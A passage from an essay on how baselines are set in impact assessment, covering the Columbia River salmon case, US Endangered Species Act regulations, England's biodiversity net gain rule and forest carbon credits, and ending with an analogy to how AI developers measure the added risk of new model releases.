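The Ninth Circuit's *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008) concerned federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers. Many young salmon and steelhead die passing these dams on their way to the sea. In 2000, the Fisheries Service found that the proposed dam operations would jeopardize eight protected species. In 2004, it found that a new plan would jeopardize none of the thirteen species it was then considering, although the Service did not point to any improvement in their condition.

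Under its new method, the Fisheries Service first imagined a "reference operation", in which the dams ran in the way it considered best for the fish. This imagined operation still included operations for irrigation, flood control and power that the Service said the dam agencies had no discretion to change. The Service then asked whether the proposed operation would be appreciably worse than the imagined one. It would consider how close the fish already were to extinction only if the answer was yes.

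The court rejected this because a series of losses, each small enough to pass, could gradually wipe out a species. It said the Act was meant to prevent such a "slow slide into oblivion". For example, if only a loss of at least 5% counted as appreciable, ten actions that each reduced a fish population by 4% would all pass, but together they would reduce it by about a third (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66).

The court required the Fisheries Service to add the effects of the proposed operation to the conditions the fish already faced, and to determine whether the combination would put them in jeopardy. It did not make the dam agencies responsible for the whole decline. Even if a species is already in jeopardy, an agency can take an action that does no further harm or improves the species' chances. But it cannot make the jeopardy worse, or push a species from precarious survival into likely extinction.

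This test measures what the action adds to a current baseline, but how serious that addition is depends on the total. A loss that a healthy population could absorb might be unacceptable for one near extinction. A limit of 5% per action, or 10 percentage points per AI model, stays the same however much harm has already accumulated.

The court also required the Fisheries Service to consider the fish's chances of recovery as well as survival. A species can persist in small numbers with no prospect of recovery, so a test of survival alone could allow a depleted population to become the accepted norm.

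The government had built the dams long before, so the court included their existence in the baseline. It excluded their operation because the agencies could still change it. The court accused the Fisheries Service of avoiding the question of what was really beyond the agencies' control. Congress had told the agencies to provide flood control and power but had left them considerable freedom over how to do it.

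### The federal definition since 2008

When the court ruled, the regulations described the baseline within the definition of an action's effects. The baseline included the past and present impacts of all human activities in the area and the expected impacts of federal projects that had already been through consultation, even if they had not yet been built.

In 2019, the two federal wildlife agencies gave the baseline a separate definition and added that it includes the consequences of ongoing activities and existing facilities that an agency has no discretion to modify. They kept this principle, with small changes in wording, when they revised the regulations in 2024.

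The added sentence resembles the court's distinction between the dams and their operation. Its effect depends on who decides what an agency can modify. A narrow reading would put only the dams in the baseline, while a broad one could also include much of their operation, as the Fisheries Service tried to do in 2004.

In November 2025, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025) proposed another revision. Agencies would evaluate the baseline "at the time of the proposed action" and describe the "current condition" reasonably expected for the species without the action. The proposal also lists considerations for deciding that an action did not cause a consequence, including that the consequence would happen regardless. This resembles the argument that an attacker refused by one AI model would use another.

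A federal court in California then struck down parts of four provisions of the existing regulations on 30 March 2026 but left the definition of the baseline unchanged, according to National Law Review's *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (2026). The court restored the 2018 definition of an action's effects, under which agencies add those effects to the baseline. The Fish and Wildlife Service considers the two definitions compatible and has appealed the ruling.

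Changing the area of comparison can make harm look small, much as changing the baseline can. Under one of the changes that the court struck down, which had applied since 2019, an action counted as damaging a species' critical habitat only if it appreciably reduced the value of that habitat "as a whole". If the habitat covers a million acres, a project that destroys 1,000 of them removes 0.1%, which may seem trivial even if those acres contain an important breeding site. The court found that the words "as a whole" contradicted the Act.

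The 2025 proposal does not appear to be final. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Significant Final Revisions to Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2026) describes final rules from July 2026 on threatened species, critical habitat and the meaning of "harm", but not the proposed change to the baseline.

### Clearing land before the survey

A landowner can change present conditions much more directly than a federal agency can. Under England's Environment Act 2021, most new developments must leave biodiversity at least 10% higher than before. Surveyors score the site's habitat by size, type and condition, normally as it stands when the developer applies for planning permission.

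This gives the owner a reason to destroy habitat before applying. Suppose a meadow is worth 20 units. The developer would have to provide 22 units after building, on the site or elsewhere. If the owner first ploughed up the meadow and reduced its value to 5 units, the developer would have to provide only 5.5. The official record would show a gain of 10%, although habitat value would have fallen by more than 70%.

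Parliament anticipated this, so if activities without planning permission lowered the habitat's value on or after 30 January 2020, the baseline is the value immediately before those activities. In the example, that is 20 units. The government introduced the bill in Parliament on that date, so owners could not use the years before the requirement came into force in 2024 to lower their baselines.

The rule applies regardless of the owner's motives or whether the activity was illegal. It also applies when a previous owner did the damage, so a developer cannot benefit by buying land that the seller has cleared. This is stricter than the approach in the Californian cases, where even illegal damage stayed in the baseline.

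But the rule leaves damage from before 2020 in the baseline, and a habitat that declines through neglect may not count as harmed by an "activity". Somebody also has to find out what the land was like before the damage, perhaps from aerial photographs or old surveys. England in effect uses a current baseline for most sites and an earlier one where people have lowered the habitat's present value.

### Forecasts of deforestation

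Forest carbon credits show what can happen when the baseline is a forecast by someone who profits from it. A project that protects a forest earns credits for the emissions it prevents, which companies buy to offset their own. The amount depends on how much forest would have disappeared without the project:

*credited saving = predicted forest loss − actual forest loss*

Nobody can observe how much forest would have been lost without the project, and project developers have usually estimated it themselves under the rules of a certification scheme. Suppose a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares would be lost without the project, and 800 are lost with it. The developer earns credits for 200 hectares. If only 850 hectares would have been lost without the project, then the project saved 50, and three quarters of the credits represent no reduction in emissions.

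In 2023, Thales West and colleagues published a study in *Science* of 26 such projects in six countries. For each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of similar areas without a project. They chose the weights so that deforestation in the combination closely matched deforestation in the project area before the project began. They then used later deforestation in the combination to estimate how much the project area would have had without the project.

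West and colleagues found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the others had reduced it by much less than claimed. For the 18 projects with enough information, the developers' forecasts implied about 89 million credits by 2020. They estimated that only 5.4 million of these, about 6%, corresponded to real reductions in emissions.

Verra, which runs the largest certification scheme, disputed the method, arguing that the comparison areas did not reflect the local causes of deforestation. This is a fair concern, because a synthetic control is also an estimate, and a poor match could hide a project's real effect. But poor matches are less likely to explain so large a gap across so many projects. Inflated forecasts may be honest mistakes, since a developer that extends a past trend will predict too much deforestation if the whole region later starts to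 protect its forests better. However, developers earn more from a high forecast, so they have less reason to correct errors in that direction.

### Control over the baseline for AI

An AI developer usually chooses its own baseline and estimates what rival models can do, so it has some of the same opportunities as a forest project. If it counts releases it expects from rivals, its baseline is a forecast too. If it counts the full capability of a model that attackers can use only with safeguards, it repeats the air district's mistake of treating what could happen as what is happening. The developer's own releases can also move the baseline. A rule like England's would compare its next model with conditions before those releases, though rivals' releases would still move the baseline. Whether past harm belongs in the baseline is harder to decide. An open-weight model, like the dams, will remain,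 so a comparison that ignored it would misstate the effect of a new release. A model that the developer hosts is more like the operation of the dams, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. Even when earlier models belong in the baseline, the salmon case suggests that the developer should add the new model's effect to the existing danger and judge the total, instead of asking only whether the latest increase is small.
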